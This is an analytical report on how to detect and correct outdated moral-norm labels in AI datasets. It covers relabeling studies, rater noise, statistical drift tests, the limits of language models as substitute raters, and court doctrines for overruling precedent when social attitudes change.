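A correlation could also miss real drift. If everyone had become exactly one step more permissive since 2020, r would be the same.

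LabintheWild could still help measure drift in social norms, because it keeps collecting answers from volunteers at no cost. The same items would have to stay online for years, and researchers would have to compare answers that similar groups of people gave at different times.

Another, cleaner test would be to repeat the labeling of 400 Social Chemistry rules that were each labeled by 50 workers instead of the usual one. The new test would use 50 similar workers per rule and the original instructions. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) compares the existing labels for these rules with answers that language models gave in August 2024. It did not measure how norms had changed since the labeling, which it lists as a limitation.

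That paper also reports that the data was collected from November 2019 to May 2020, a period that includes the start of the pandemic. Forbes and colleagues left these dates out of their own paper on the dataset. Their instructions to workers gave an example of a social norm, that it is good to shake hands with an opponent even after losing. A worker who labeled that rule in November could reasonably have disagreed with one who labeled it in April.

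### Online comments rated in 2017, 2022 and 2023

Researchers have had the same material rated again more often in toxicity detection, where AI systems learn to recognize rude or hateful comments. *Modeling Subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in Toxic Comment Identification* (Dutta, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) compared three rounds of ratings of comments from one collection. The 2017 round used ordinary raters. The 2022 round used African American raters, LGBTQ raters, and a control group who were neither. For the 2023 round, the researchers picked 50 comments from the earlier rounds and gave them to ten experts, six with at least five years' experience of rating subjective material and four with one year.

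To compare two groups, the researchers measured how far raters from one agreed with raters from the other beyond what chance would produce (xRR, for cross-replication reliability). People disagree about toxicity even within a group, so they also adjusted this figure for each group's internal agreement, IRR:

normalized xRR = xRR / √(IRR₁ × IRR₂)

A value of 1 means the two groups agree with each other about as well as members of the same group do. For the 2017 raters and the 2022 control group, the value is 0.117 / √(0.136 × 0.240) = 0.65.

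| Groups compared | Normalized agreement |
|---|---|
| The 2022 groups with one another | 0.80 to 0.84 |
| 2017 raters with the 2022 groups | 0.57 to 0.66 |
| 2017 raters with the two 2023 expert groups | 0.73 and 0.85 |
| 2022 control group with the two 2023 expert groups | 0.19 and 0.42 |

Dutta and colleagues conclude that raters' backgrounds matter more than the date. The top half of the table looks like drift, since raters from the same year agree better than raters five years apart. But if the date were the main influence, the 2023 experts should most resemble the 2022 raters, and they are much closer to the 2017 raters.

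The figures for the experts are rough because they come from ten people and 50 comments. Agreement between the two expert groups was 1.07, which would mean the experts agreed better across groups than within them. Agreement scores also can't show whether raters became stricter or more lenient.

Even asking the same raters again could give a misleading picture of how much norms have moved. According to *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026), labels for abusive language shift between labeling sessions and with working conditions. The paper's own hate speech experiment tests how an AI system should share decisions with a person whose accuracy changes, but the researchers simulated that person. They describe the resulting curves as stylized test cases that do not fit any real annotator.

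### Reddit verdicts across the years

The forum r/AmItheAsshole has years of dated verdicts from a very large community, but there seems to be no published comparison of them across years. A simple comparison would not measure norm drift anyway.

*Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit* (2021) collected 1,260,818 comments with verdicts on 7,500 posts. About 57% of the comments found the poster not at fault, 30% found the poster at fault, and the rest blamed everyone or no one. If the share of "at fault" verdicts rose to 40% in a later sample, voters might have become stricter, different people might be voting, or people might be posting about worse behavior. The last of these would be a change in P(s) rather than norm drift.

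Matching similar posts from different years would help only a little, because the way a story is told affects the verdict. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) rewrote 2,939 posts from early 2025 and gave both versions to four language models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Small edits to the text changed 7.5% of verdicts, little more than the models' own inconsistency. Retelling the same conflict from a different point of view changed 24.3%. People may be less easily swayed than these models, but two similar posts will differ in far more than point of view.

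The sound way to measure how far norms have moved is to ask new people to judge the old posts. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, to study social influence. They chose 135 disputes from a collection of Reddit posts that ends in April 2020, each with at least 50 verdicts from the time, and asked 2,159 participants to judge two each. Participants gave their verdicts before they learned anything about the Reddit votes. This provides about 32 new verdicts per dispute to compare with the originals.

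Chen and colleagues did not look for drift in their data, and a reanalysis would need care. Reddit users choose to comment and can read one another's replies, while the survey participants answered alone. The study also deliberately included many disputes on which Reddit users had split. Still, if the new verdicts differed from Reddit's in a consistent direction on one kind of dispute, such as those about money, and not on others, a general difference between Reddit users and survey participants would not explain that pattern well.

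### Classifiers that lose accuracy on later data

Hate speech researchers often assume that labels become outdated. *From Ground Trust to Truth* (2025), a study of Korean political discourse, describes even the newest of the earlier Korean datasets of offensive language, from March 2022, as considerably outdated. Much of the evidence for this view comes from classifiers, models that sort texts into categories such as "hateful" and "harmless", which researchers train on texts from one period and test on texts from a later one.

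Studies consistently find that hate speech classifiers do much worse on texts written long before or after their training data, according to *HALTT* (2026), which introduces a dictionary of hateful terms and their changing senses. *No Time Like the Present* (2022), a paper on moderating German-language comments, reviews results from several text classification tasks in which the F1 score, an accuracy measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, fell by as much as 40 points. The decline was usually gradual, but classifiers that judged attitudes to vaccines suddenly lost about 20% of their performance in early 2020.

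Such losses are weak evidence of norm drift. A later test set has new texts as well as new labels, and the new texts alone can often explain the losses. In early 2020, people began to write about a virus that was absent from the vaccine classifiers' training data. The classifiers' makers may not have changed their idea of a positive or negative remark. Hate speech also changes, because the people who write it keep inventing slurs and finding new targets.

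To separate the effects of new raters and new texts, researchers could have new raters relabel the old texts and then test the old classifier against both sets of labels. Any drop in performance on the old texts would have to come from the raters, and any further drop on new texts would come mostly from changes in language and subject.

The existing figures are also hard to apply to current systems. *Hatevolution* (2025), which examines 20 newer models, reports that earlier work on hate speech over time used simple statistical methods or models based on BERT, a language model from 2018. The earlier studies also cover short periods. In those surveyed in *Building for Tomorrow* (2022), the hate speech data runs from 2012 to 2017.

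### How many everyday verdicts are likely to be stale?

No one has measured this share directly, but the 22-society comparison allows a rough estimate. Averaged over all the societies, the rating of a typical behavior moved 0.21 points in either direction over about 22 years. Ratings moved more within individual societies, because changes in opposite directions partly canceled out in the average. The spread between societies implies a typical change of about 0.33 points in any one of them. If the change was steady, ratings would move between 0.10 and 0.15 points in ten years and half that in five.

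Most shifts of this size don't affect a label, because a label changes only when the average rating crosses a boundary between two labels. Suppose that average ratings are spread evenly over a range R, that k boundaries lie within the range, and that the average shift is d. Then, as long as the shifts are small,

share of stale labels ≈ k × d / R

If the middle of the scale is zero, the scale runs from −2 to 2, so R is about 4. A label of "acceptable" or "unacceptable" has one boundary, at zero, while a five-step label like the one in Social Chemistry 101 has four boundaries.

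| Type of label | Stale after 5 years | Stale after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable or unacceptable | 1–2% | 2–4% |
| Five steps | 5–8% | 10–15% |

These figures are probably somewhat low. They use changes averaged over ten situations, so a behavior that became more acceptable at parties and less acceptable at work would seem not to have moved. Change may also have come in bursts, in which case labels would go stale much faster in some ten-year periods than in others. But the estimate for single societies is inflated by some sampling error. Doubling the figures would be a reasonable allowance, and would mean that no more than about 8% of simple labels are stale after ten years. This fits the panel surveys, in which Vaisey and Kiley found little detectable drift on most questions over four years.

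Norms on contested subjects have changed faster, as Gallup's polls on moral issues also show. Strimling and colleagues found that the odds of accepting homosexuality rose by a factor of 1.9 per decade. At that rate, acceptance would rise from 40% to 56% in ten years, reversing the majority verdict. The 12 behaviors in the international study include flirting and kissing but nothing about divorce, gender roles or raising children, which are common subjects on advice forums. A dataset drawn from such forums should therefore age faster than the table suggests.

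Social Chemistry 101 is now almost seven years old. By the unadjusted estimate, between 7% and 10% of its five-step labels would be out of date, or roughly 20,000 to 30,000 of its 292,000 rules. Most of these are probably rules where opinion was already close to the boundary between two labels. Even if opinion changed as fast as it did on homosexuality, a view held by 10% of people would reach only 17% after ten years, so the majority judgment would stay the same.

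## Telling a change in norms from noise in the ratings

New ratings can differ from old ones even when norms have not changed, because people do not always answer the same moral question the same way. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens over a few days, which is too short for norms to shift much. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. They saw eight facts about each patient, such as how many years of life the patient would gain, how many children depended on them and how many violent crimes they had committed.

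The analysis covers only the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. Each session had 60 comparisons, and sessions were about 45 hours apart. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients and facts in a new order each time to make the repeats harder to recognize.

Response stability is the share of times that a person gave their most common answer to a repeated comparison. Someone who saw a comparison ten times and chose the same patient eight times has a response stability of 0.8. On average, people gave an answer other than their most common one 6 to 20% of the time. This happened least often when seven of the eight facts favored the same patient, and more often when different facts favored different patients.

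A smaller study by some of the same researchers, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), found a similar pattern. Participants answered the same questions about which patient should receive a kidney in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They changed their answers 10 to 18% of the time on controversial choices, and about 1% of the time or less where nearly everyone agreed. In the second of two experiments, participants had to confirm each choice and went back in fewer than 2% of cases, so accidental clicks explain little of the inconsistency.

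Such inconsistency is a serious problem for datasets with one rater per verdict. If a person departs from their usual answer 15% of the time, two of their answers will differ with probability 2 × 0.15 × 0.85, or about 26%. By the rough estimate from repeated ratings, only 2 to 4% of simple labels become outdated in ten years. Everyday verdicts are probably easier than kidney dilemmas, some of which the researchers designed to be hard, so raters are probably more consistent on them. But when one new rating contradicts one old rating, noise is still a likelier explanation than a change in norms.

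The share of a whole group that gives a verdict is more dependable. Let π be the share of people whose usual answer is "wrong", and e the chance that a person departs from their usual answer. The expected share of "wrong" answers is then

π(1 − e) + (1 − π)e = e + (1 − 2e)π

If the rate of inconsistency, e, stays the same, inconsistency alone can't make the expected share change, but it makes real changes look smaller. With e at 0.15, a true shift of 16 points would appear as about 11.

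### Legitimate and arbitrary change

People may also change how they decide, and not just individual answers. For each person and session, Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model that predicted the person's choices from the facts about the patients. They then compared the predictions of models from different sessions on 10,000 random comparisons. Model stability is the agreement between two sessions' models beyond what chance would produce:

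model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models agree on 85% of comparisons and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is 0.7. Model stability was slightly lower for sessions that were further apart (correlation −0.12).

This instability made people harder to predict. Splitting participants at the median on both measures put 147 people in a group that was stable on both and 153 in one that was unstable on both. AI models trained on some of the answers and tested on others had error rates 5 to 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group, depending on the type of model. In three of four tests, predictions for the unstable group also got worse as more questions passed since training.

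Keswani and colleagues argue that AI systems should follow "legitimate" changes, such as those that come from further reflection, and ignore arbitrary ones caused by tiredness or inattention. In practice, the two are hard to tell apart. Many of the more stable participants came to rely more heavily on whichever fact mattered most to them. Practice may have clarified their views, or they may have been tired and looking for a shortcut. Either explanation would fit the same choices, so researchers would have to ask participants for their reasons.

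The researchers also argue that the changes weren't just random noise, because people changed their answers more often on comparisons they found difficult. But random noise would also produce this pattern, since a small disturbance can change a close decision.

### Designing a drift test

To detect norm drift despite this noise, the maintainers of a dataset need anchor cases, which they put unchanged to new raters at regular intervals. Each round of ratings is a wave. A drift test could work as follows:

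1. Choose the anchor cases before collecting new ratings. Most should be cases where opinion might move. The rest should be controls, where there is no reason to expect a change.
2. Keep the description, question, answer options and instructions the same. Ask for a short reason after the rating, when it can no longer affect the answer.
3. Recruit new raters from the same source and under the same rules as before.
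4. Reweight the answers to correct for differences in age, gender and other recorded characteristics.
5. Test whether the difference between waves is larger than chance would explain.
6. Pool cases on the same subject, to find changes too small to see in a single case.

Controls are useful because a new wave may contain worse raters. If a fifth of the new raters clicked at random on a yes-or-no question, agreement with a verdict that 99% of people used to give would fall to about 89%, and the maintainers would know that something was wrong with the sample. The maintainers also need controls on which people are divided, because a nearly unanimous verdict would hardly move if the new raters were only a little stricter.

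Careless raters are common in opt-in surveys, which anyone can join for a reward. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) tested three ways to screen them out, and one, matching people to voter files, increased error because it removed genuine respondents. AI makes cheating even easier. In an example from Pew, someone with five AI accounts that each take 200 surveys a day at $1 per survey could make $30,000 a month. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, labeled Social Chemistry 101 before today's chatbots existed. A new wave of ratings from the same marketplace might include AI-generated answers.

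The comparison should also use all the answers, not just the most common one. *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) assembled 10,360 pairs of survey results, each covering the same question in the same country at two dates. In 68.2% of the pairs where answers had shifted, the most common answer stayed the same. In Bangladesh, for example, the share of people who called army rule "very bad" fell from 70% in 1996 to 39% in 2018, but "very bad" was still the most common answer.

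For answers in a fixed order, Saha and colleagues measure change with the Wasserstein distance. Let F(k) be the share of people who chose option k or an earlier one, and K the number of options. Then

W = (|F_new(1) − F_old(1)| + … + |F_new(K − 1) − F_old(K − 1)|) / (K − 1)

W is 0 if nothing changed and 1 if everyone moved from one end of the scale to the other. For the Bangladeshi question, it is about 0.25. Because W ignores the direction of change, maintainers would also need to check whether the average answer rose or fell.

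### One rule with 50 raters

The 400 Social Chemistry rules that 50 workers each labeled are the closest thing to ready-made anchor cases in the major norm datasets. The dataset's creators also hold information on the workers' age, gender and income, which they shared with the researchers behind *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*

Suppose that 34 of the original 50 workers judged an act "bad" or "very bad", and that 26 of 50 new raters do. (These numbers are invented.) The share who consider the act wrong has fallen from 68% to 52%, and 60% of all 100 raters consider it wrong. The usual test divides the difference by the amount that chance would typically produce:

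z = (0.68 − 0.52) / √(0.60 × 0.40 × (1/50 + 1/50)) = 0.16 / 0.098 ≈ 1.6

A result is significant at the 5% level if z is at least 1.96. Here z is 1.6, and a difference this large would turn up about 10% of the time even if norms had not changed. The 95% interval for the fall runs from −3 to 35 points, so opinion may have barely moved or may have reversed.

More raters would help. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from p₁ to p₂ at the 5% level, each wave needs about

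n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

raters. For a change from 68% to 52%, this comes to about 143.

A shift of 16 points is large, about as far as acceptance of homosexuality would move in a decade at the rate measured across many societies. Comparing two waves of 50 raters each would detect it only 38% of the time. Nobody can add raters to the original wave, so even an unlimited number of new raters would raise the chance to only about two in three.

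Part of the fall might also come from an age difference between the two groups of raters. Suppose 40% of the original raters were under 30, compared with 70% of the new ones. Among the new raters, 16 of the 35 younger people and 10 of the 15 older people judge the act wrong. If the younger group is given a weight of 40%, as in the first wave, the new share is 0.4 × 16/35 + 0.6 × 10/15 = 58%, and the fall shrinks from 16 points to 10.

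Reweighting makes the estimate less precise. Each of the 15 older raters now counts for more, so the 50 answers are only about as informative as 35 equally weighted ones, and z drops to 0.9. Maintainers should match raters on age, not year of birth. Today's 25-year-olds belong to a different generation from the 25-year-olds of 2006, and matching on birth year would remove the generational replacement that causes much real drift. If the population has aged, the raters in each wave should match the age distribution of that year's population.

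Weights can correct only for recorded characteristics. Research Live's *Synthetic surveys comparable to traditional research, finds study* describes a comparison of survey platforms led by Michael Muthukrishna and Ben Warner. With the same questionnaire and demographic quotas, estimates of how people would vote differed by 10 to 20 points between platforms, mostly because the platforms had different kinds of respondents. A change of platform between waves could therefore produce the whole 16-point fall.

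### Four hundred rules at once

Testing many rules also produces false alarms. Even if no norm had changed, a test at the 5% level would flag about 20 of the 400 rules. These false alarms would tend to come in clusters because only 100 people labeled all 400 rules between them. An unusually strict group of raters would shift the ratings of many rules in the same direction.

If opinion really has shifted by 16 points on 40 of the rules, the test with 50 raters per wave would detect about 15 of those shifts. It would also flag 18 rules on which opinion had not changed, so more than half of the flagged rules would be false alarms.

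False-discovery control limits the share of false alarms among the flagged rules. In the standard version, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the maintainers calculate a p-value for each rule, which is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if nothing had changed. They sort the m p-values from smallest to largest, choose an acceptable share of false alarms q, and find the largest k for which

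p₍ₖ₎ ≤ k × q / m

They then flag the first k rules. If q is 10% and m is 400, a rule flagged alone needs a p-value of 0.00025 or less, but the last of 22 flagged rules can have a p-value as high as 0.0055.

In the example with 40 changed rules, this would usually flag one rule or none with 50 raters per wave, which avoids false alarms but misses nearly all the drift. With 143 raters per wave, it would flag about 22 rules, of which 20 had really changed.

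Pooling related rules makes better use of a small number of raters. If 25 rules concern unmarried couples living together, for example, maintainers can test whether the average verdict on all 25 has changed. They first have to reverse the answers for some rules so that a more permissive attitude always shifts the average in the same direction. They should also choose the groups before seeing the results, because afterwards they could easily find a group that seems to have changed.

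The 25 rules have 1,250 judgments per wave. With 100 people in all, each would contribute about 12 or 13 judgments, which would not be independent because a strict person is likely to be strict repeatedly. If judgments by the same person correlate at 0.1 (an assumption), the 1,250 judgments carry about as much information as 580 independent ones. The table shows the smallest change that each design would detect 80% of the time when about 60% of raters consider the act wrong.

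| Design, per wave | Smallest change detected |
|---|---|
| One rule, 50 raters | 27 points |
| One rule, 143 raters | 16 points |
| One rule, 500 raters | 9 points |
| 25 pooled rules, 50 raters each from the same 100 people | 8 points |
| 25 pooled rules, 50 different raters for each | 5.5 points |

A pooled result shows that attitudes to a subject have moved, but not which verdicts are stale. It can still improve the estimate for a single rule. Suppose the rules in a group moved by 6 points on average, and the true changes in individual rules are typically within about 5 points of that average. With 50 raters per wave, the measured change in a single rule has a standard error of about 10 points, so it should get only about a fifth of the weight, and the group average should get the rest. If that rule appeared to move by 16 points, the best estimate of its true change would be about 8.

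### Changes in wording and survey method

The original question wording is sometimes a poor measure of opinion. Social Chemistry workers labeled the judgment a rule expressed, not their own view, so nearly everyone would label "it is tacky to withdraw an invitation" as "bad" in any year, even if most people had come to think withdrawing one was fine. The field for how many people would agree with a rule is no better as a baseline, because agreement among its 50-rater labels was no higher than chance.

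New raters could therefore answer the original question and also give their own opinion. Their answers to the original question could be compared with the old labels, and their opinions would provide a better baseline for future waves. Half should see the questions in one order and half in the other, in case the first answer influences the second.

Maintainers who want to replace a wording can run both versions in the same wave and randomly assign each rater to one. If 52% judge an act wrong in the old wording and 60% in the new one, the 8-point difference comes from the wording or chance, because norms were the same for both halves. Maintainers can then subtract 8 points from later results when comparing them with the original wave. With 143 raters in each half, though, this correction has a standard error of about 6 points.

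When a survey changes its method, the old and new methods also need to overlap. If the General Social Survey had run interviews and online questionnaires side by side for one wave when it switched during the pandemic, researchers could more easily have separated the effect of the switch from real changes in opinion.

Raters may understand an old description in a new way even if its wording hasn't changed. The reasons they give can show when this has happened, or when a verdict has changed because an act has become safer or more common.

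### Language models as substitute raters

At 143 raters per rule, one wave would take 57,200 ratings for the 400 rules and about 42 million for all 292,000 Social Chemistry rules. Language models could supply that many ratings cheaply, and they predict people's average judgments of everyday behavior well.

In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) used the American ratings from January 2023, this time covering 37 behaviors in 15 situations. They asked models to estimate the average rating of each combination from 0 to 9. GPT-4.5's estimates explained 89% of the variation and were closer to the average than the ratings of any of the 555 human participants. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each did better than at least 96% of the participants. The comparison favors the models somewhat, because they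 were estimating the average while the participants gave their own ratings.

GPT-4.5's ratings aren't accurate enough to measure drift. They were off by 0.68 points on average, or about 8% of the scale, while the rating of a typical behavior in the 22-society comparison moved by about 7% of the scale in a single society over two decades. Averaging several models would not remove the errors, because different models tend to make the same ones. For example, three of the four models rated reading in church far too low, perhaps because they failed to account for hymns and prayers.

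If a model made the same error for every year, the error would cancel out in a comparison of two years. To test whether models can predict change, Saha and colleagues asked six of them, including GPT-5.4, how people in a given country had answered a survey question in an earlier and a later year. They left out the quarter of questions on which each model did worst. Where opinion had shifted, a model's predictions for the two years were still both closer to the real answers from one year than to those from the other in 80 to 87% of cases. The models often got the direction of large changes right but underestimated their size. Where opinion had been stable, they predicted a noticeable change about a third of the time.

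The models correctly predicted the direction of large shifts in 82 to 94% of cases on family and life priorities, but in only about half of cases on democracy and social inequality.

Asking models to imitate individual respondents doesn't solve the problem. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found that none of four models predicted people's answers better than the best simple statistical method based on those people's demographics. The models also exaggerated differences between groups. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the simulated answers. Larger models did not exaggerate less. If maintainers reweighted such answers as the population changed, they would also exaggerate how much that change affected norms.

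Chapekis, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, also found that simulated surveys estimate public opinion poorly, especially for groups such as Republicans and Black adults. According to a companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, these surveys make some answers look nearly universal.

Switching from human raters to models between waves could look like a change in norms. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) reports that all the models tested varied less in their answers than people did. Most closed models came close to human ratings, but open models rated norm violations as more wrong than people did. A dataset with human ratings in the first wave and an open model's ratings in the second might therefore seem to show that norms had become stricter.

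The more basic problem is circularity. Suppose that acceptance of some behavior rose steadily from 40% in 2006 to 80% in 2026, and that a dataset from 2016 records 60%. A model that gave equal weight to texts from the whole period would also estimate 60%, and would appear to confirm a figure that is 20 points out of date. The model may also have learned the answer from the dataset, since Social Chemistry 101 is public. If maintainers then used the model's answers to update the dataset, and developers trained the next model on it, the old norm would persist without anyone checking it.

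However, *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) found that models lean toward contemporary opinion. It suggests this may be because present-day annotators provide the fine-tuning feedback and the internet has made recent opinions easier to collect. This lean reduces the problem but does not remove it. When Saha and colleagues did not name a year, the models' predictions were closest to the newest survey in only 46 to 48% of cases, and to an older one in the rest.

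A more capable model may draw better conclusions from old text, but it can't learn from that text how opinion changed afterward. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns found that simulated respondents came within about 2 points of a real poll on presidential approval and voting intentions, but were off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Their company, Verasight, sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in this result. Letting the model search for recent polls would help, but it would then be relying on ratings collected from people, and most verdicts in a norm dataset concern matters that nobody polls, such as whether to withdraw a wedding invitation.

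Models could still reduce the number of human ratings needed. Maintainers could have people rate a random sample of cases, have a model estimate all of them, and use the sample to correct the model's average error. If the model was 5 points too strict on average in the sample, they would lower its average for the remaining cases by 5 points. They could repeat this in each wave to estimate how far norms had moved overall. The correction would not make individual estimates reliable, so maintainers would still need to ask people before changing the verdict on any one case.

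## When courts abandon a precedent because norms have changed

When a drift test shows that people no longer give a stored verdict, the dataset's maintainers still have to decide whether to replace it. Courts have long made similar decisions. Judges normally follow a precedent even if they think it was a mistake, but occasionally they overrule one, declaring that courts should no longer follow it. In a few well-known cases they did so partly because moral views had changed, and they had to say what counted as proof of the change.

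### Why judges follow decisions they disagree with

Caputo's *Alignment as Jurisprudence* quotes the legal scholar P. S. Atiyah, who says the core of a system of precedent is that judges must sometimes follow decisions they disagree with. Caputo compares precedent to an AI model's training data, since both carry patterns from the past into new situations.

The usual reasons for following precedent are equal treatment, predictability and reliance. Two people who did the same thing should not get different results because they had different judges. People also need to know the law before they act, and someone who signed a 20-year lease under one rule could lose a lot of money if the rule changes. In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), which ended the constitutional right to abortion in the U.S., the Supreme Court majority added that precedent saves the cost of arguing settled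 questions again and restrains overconfident judges. Most of these reasons apply whether or not the earlier decision was right.

Precedents carry less weight in constitutional cases because Congress can't correct the Supreme Court's mistakes by passing a clearer law, as it can when the Court misreads an ordinary one. Constitutional amendments are so difficult to pass that a misreading of the Constitution usually stands until the Court itself corrects it.

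### How courts overrule themselves

The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, ruled in 1898 that it could not depart from its own decisions. In a speech on precedent, the UK Supreme Court judge Lord Reed said the Law Lords thought overruling past decisions would undermine confidence in settled law, and that they accepted some individual hardship to avoid this.

In July 1966 the court gave up this rule. Gardiner (1966), the Lord Chancellor, announced in the Practice Statement that the Law Lords would still treat past decisions as normally binding but would depart from one "when it appears right to do so". They would bear in mind the danger of upsetting existing contracts, property settlements and tax arrangements, and the special need for certainty in criminal law. The statement contains no other test. In a newspaper report from the time, Papers Past's *Legal Precedent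 Rule Relaxed*, a spokesman gives a decision influenced by outdated conditions as an example of when the court might use the new power.

In *British Railways Board v Herrington* (1972), the Law Lords departed from a 1929 decision under which landowners owed trespassers, even children, little more than a duty not to harm them deliberately or recklessly. The case concerned a six-year-old boy who got through a broken railway fence and was severely burned on a live rail. Lord Pearson, one of the judges, wrote that physical and social changes had made the old rule obsolete.

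The US Supreme Court has a more detailed test. In *Dobbs*, the majority weighed five factors:

- **The nature of the error.** Some wrong decisions do much more damage than others.
- **The quality of the reasoning.** The majority argued that *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 abortion decision, had no adequate basis in the Constitution's text, in history or in earlier cases.
- **Workability.** Courts should be able to apply a rule consistently. Appeals courts had repeatedly disagreed about which abortion laws placed an "undue burden" on women.
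- **Effects on other areas of law.** A decision may force judges to make exceptions to unrelated rules.
- **Reliance.** The majority counted only concrete plans, such as those people make around property and contracts.

Hoyer (2026) describes the five factors in *Dobbs* as a version of the doctrine that five justices were willing to agree on, at least for that case. The list has changed over time. Johnson notes in the *UC Davis Law Review* that the factors in *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992) included changes in the law and in factual circumstances, neither of which is among the five in *Dobbs*.

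Critics doubt that such lists constrain judges much. *In Search of Lost Reliance* (2026) argues that the Court often lacks clear standards for assessing reliance. A *Reason* commentary on *Dobbs* concludes that the debate about precedent depended largely on how bad each side thought *Roe* was in the first place.

The U.S. Supreme Court overruled two more precedents in June 2026, neither because moral views had changed. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, it overruled a 1935 decision that had let Congress protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal by the president. The majority cited the decision's poor reasoning, its inconsistency with other cases, its unworkability and a lack of legitimate reliance on it. *A President Unbound* objects that the majority gave precedent little, if any, weight.

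A day later, the U.S. Supreme Court overruled a 2001 decision that allowed limits on what parties spend in coordination with their candidates, according to the FEC's case summary, *National Republican Senatorial Committee et al v. Federal Election Commission et al* (2026). The Court explained that its more recent decisions had already rejected the earlier ruling's reasoning.

### Wrong from the start or out of date?

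The justices in *Dobbs* also disagreed about whether a precedent can be overruled when nothing has changed except the judges' view of it. Breyer, Sotomayor and Kagan (2022), dissenting, wanted the Court to point to major changes in law or fact that had undermined the precedent's original basis. They argued that landmark overrulings had responded to such changes and to new attitudes across society, as when *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954) rejected racial segregation in public schools.

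The *Dobbs* majority answered that *Plessy v. Ferguson*, the 1896 decision that *Brown* overruled, was egregiously wrong the day the Court issued it, and that nobody should have had to wait half a century for attitudes to change. The majority also cited a 1943 decision that schools could not force children to salute the flag against their beliefs. That decision overruled one only three years old, and the majority saw no change in between other than the Court's recognition of its mistake.

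Like a precedent, a stored verdict can be wrong from the start or go out of date, but "wrong" has a narrower meaning for a norm dataset than for a court. The justices in *Plessy* claimed to state what the Constitution required, and they could be wrong about that no matter how many people agreed with them. A stored verdict records what people thought, so a 1972 dataset that recorded widespread support for banning interracial marriage would have been accurate. The claim that the ban was already unjust in 1972 is a moral one, which new ratings cannot confirm or refute.

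Maintainers have to examine how a label was made to show that it was a mistake, whereas showing that it has become outdated requires measurements from two dates.

### From *Bowers* to *Lawrence*

In *Bowers v. Hardwick* (1986), the US Supreme Court voted five to four to uphold a Georgia law under which police had arrested a man for having sex with another man in his own bedroom. The majority noted that sodomy was illegal in every state until 1961 and was still illegal in 24 states and the District of Columbia. The Court overruled *Bowers* in *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003).

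Justice Anthony Kennedy's majority opinion used both kinds of argument. Kennedy wrote that *Bowers* had been wrong when the Court decided it, partly because it misread the history of such laws. He also described an "emerging awareness" that adults should be free to decide how to conduct their private sexual lives. As evidence, he noted that the number of states with bans had fallen from 25 to 13 (counting the District of Columbia as a state), that prosecutions were rare, and that the European Court of Human Rights had ruled against a similar law in Northern Ireland in 1981.

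Justice Antonin Scalia replied in dissent that an awareness that is still emerging cannot be deeply rooted in the nation's history and tradition, which was the Court's own test for an unwritten right. He argued that if opinion had changed, people could persuade their legislatures to repeal the laws, as many already had. This did little for people in the 13 states that still had such laws, but it is a serious objection to treating a trend as proof, because the repeals showed both that opinion was changing and that legislatures could respond without the Court.

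### Counting state legislatures

In some areas of law, the rule itself depends on changing moral views. The Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids "cruel and unusual punishments", and since *Trop v. Dulles* (1958) the Supreme Court has interpreted the phrase according to "evolving standards of decency". A decision that a punishment is acceptable is therefore partly a finding about the standards of its time, much like a stored verdict.

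In 1989 the Court allowed the execution of people with intellectual disabilities. Only two states that used the death penalty prohibited such executions, and the majority did not consider this a national consensus. By *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002) the number had risen to 18, and the Court reversed its position. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for the majority that the number mattered less than the consistent direction of change. He also noted that few of the remaining states carried out such executions.

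*Roper v. Simmons* (2005) did the same for offenders who were under 18 at the time of the crime, although only five states had abandoned the practice since the Court allowed it in 1989. In both cases the justices also judged the punishment for themselves, considering, for example, whether these offenders were less to blame than other offenders and whether the threat of execution would deter them.

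Scalia objected to how the majority in *Roper* counted states. In both cases, 18 of the 38 states with the death penalty, or 47%, exempted the group in question. The *Roper* majority also counted the 12 states with no death penalty, to reach 30 of 50, or 60%. Scalia compared this to polling the Amish about electric cars. The majority's count is defensible if the question is whether Americans accept the execution of juveniles, since states that reject all executions also reject executing juveniles. Scalia's count is better if the question is whether juveniles deserve an exemption from an otherwise acceptable punishment. Maintainers of a norm dataset face a similar choice when they decide whether people who never drive should rate drivers' manners.

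Another of Scalia's objections was that the consistent trend that impressed Stevens in *Atkins* was weak evidence. Almost every death penalty state had allowed these executions at the beginning, so change could go in only one direction. A drift test has the same problem if maintainers choose only verdicts that were once nearly unanimous, since opinion on those can hardly move except away from the old verdict. Scalia also thought the laws were too recent to show a settled view, because the oldest was only 14 years old.

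Chief Justice William Rehnquist criticized the use of opinion polls in *Atkins* because results depend on whom pollsters ask, how they choose respondents and how they word the questions. The same problems make new ratings hard to compare with old ones. Counting state laws avoids some of these problems, but legislatures can lag behind opinion, and a count gives Wyoming as much weight as California.

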